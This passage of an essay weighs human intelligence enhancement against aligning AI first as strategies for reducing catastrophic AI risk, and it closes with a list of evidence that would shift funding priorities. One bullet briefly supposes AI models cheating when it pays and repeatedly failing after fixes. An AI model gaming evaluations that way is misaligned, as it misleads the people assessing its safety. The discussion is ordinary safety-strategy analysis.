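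The obvious objection is that many enhanced people would build AI and make it arrive sooner. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, but replies that a society that steers its cleverest people into dangerous work has a serious problem that more intelligence might help to solve. That helps little if AI arrives first. AI companies already employ some extremely clever people who say the technology could be catastrophic and build it anyway. Greater intelligence might not change that while money, status and competition still give them reasons to continue. The argument about curing diseases and increasing wealth is more convincing, but it requires a large enhanced population, which would take the longest to produce.

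Another option is to align AI first and then have it develop enhancement. According to Bostrom's 2014 chapter, a successful superintelligence could raise people's abilities far beyond the present human range. It could presumably do this more safely than today's scientists, and nobody would have to rush enhancement to win a race. This order also fits the likely timetable best. Its weakness is that people would have to solve alignment without the help that enhancement was supposed to provide. Whether the plan is good or terrible therefore depends on whether current researchers can solve alignment, which Yudkowsky and Soares believe they can't.

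Pursuing both routes at once doesn't require being sure who is right. In his essay for The Conversation, Bostrom recommended working on the control problem in the meantime, however long that turned out to be. The two kinds of work mostly need different people, because a specialist in human eggs can't easily become an AI safety researcher. Enhancement research also receives so little money that a large increase would take little from work on AI.

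Enhancement could then serve as insurance in case AI takes much longer than expected or governments agree to a lasting halt. Suppose the chance of such a delay is 10%, and enhanced people would then lower the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 20%. The overall risk would fall by one percentage point (0.10 × 0.10). That would be worth a lot of money, but it is a poor reason to move people away from AI safety work, which matters whether AI arrives early or late.

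### What should change a decision-maker's mind

Several observations would justify changing the order or moving money from one approach to another:

- If independent evaluators found that several generations of AI models behaved well in unfamiliar situations, even when cheating would have paid, there would be less need to wait for enhanced researchers. If the same failures kept returning after developers thought they had fixed them, the case for a halt would be stronger.
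- If governments agreed to a halt, caught a serious violation and stopped it without the agreement falling apart, a yearly collapse risk of 1% or less would become more believable. Long-term enhancement research would then deserve much more money.
- If a treatment made working scientists clearly better at unfamiliar research problems within a year or two, enhancement would no longer have to wait for children to grow up. Healthy primates born from eggs and sperm grown in a laboratory would be a smaller step forward, because they would shorten only the development stage.
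- If AI progress slowed sharply for several years despite heavy investment, enhancement and emulation would both have more time to matter. One disappointing model would not be enough to show this.
- If a brain-mapping project led directly to a much more capable AI, funders should become more cautious about emulation. They could be less cautious if researchers emulated a mouse that learned like the original and AI companies found nothing in the work to copy.
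- If the ablest AI researchers increasingly chose safety work over building more powerful models, Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancement would look better. If they kept moving the other way, a larger supply of brilliant people might simply make the race faster.
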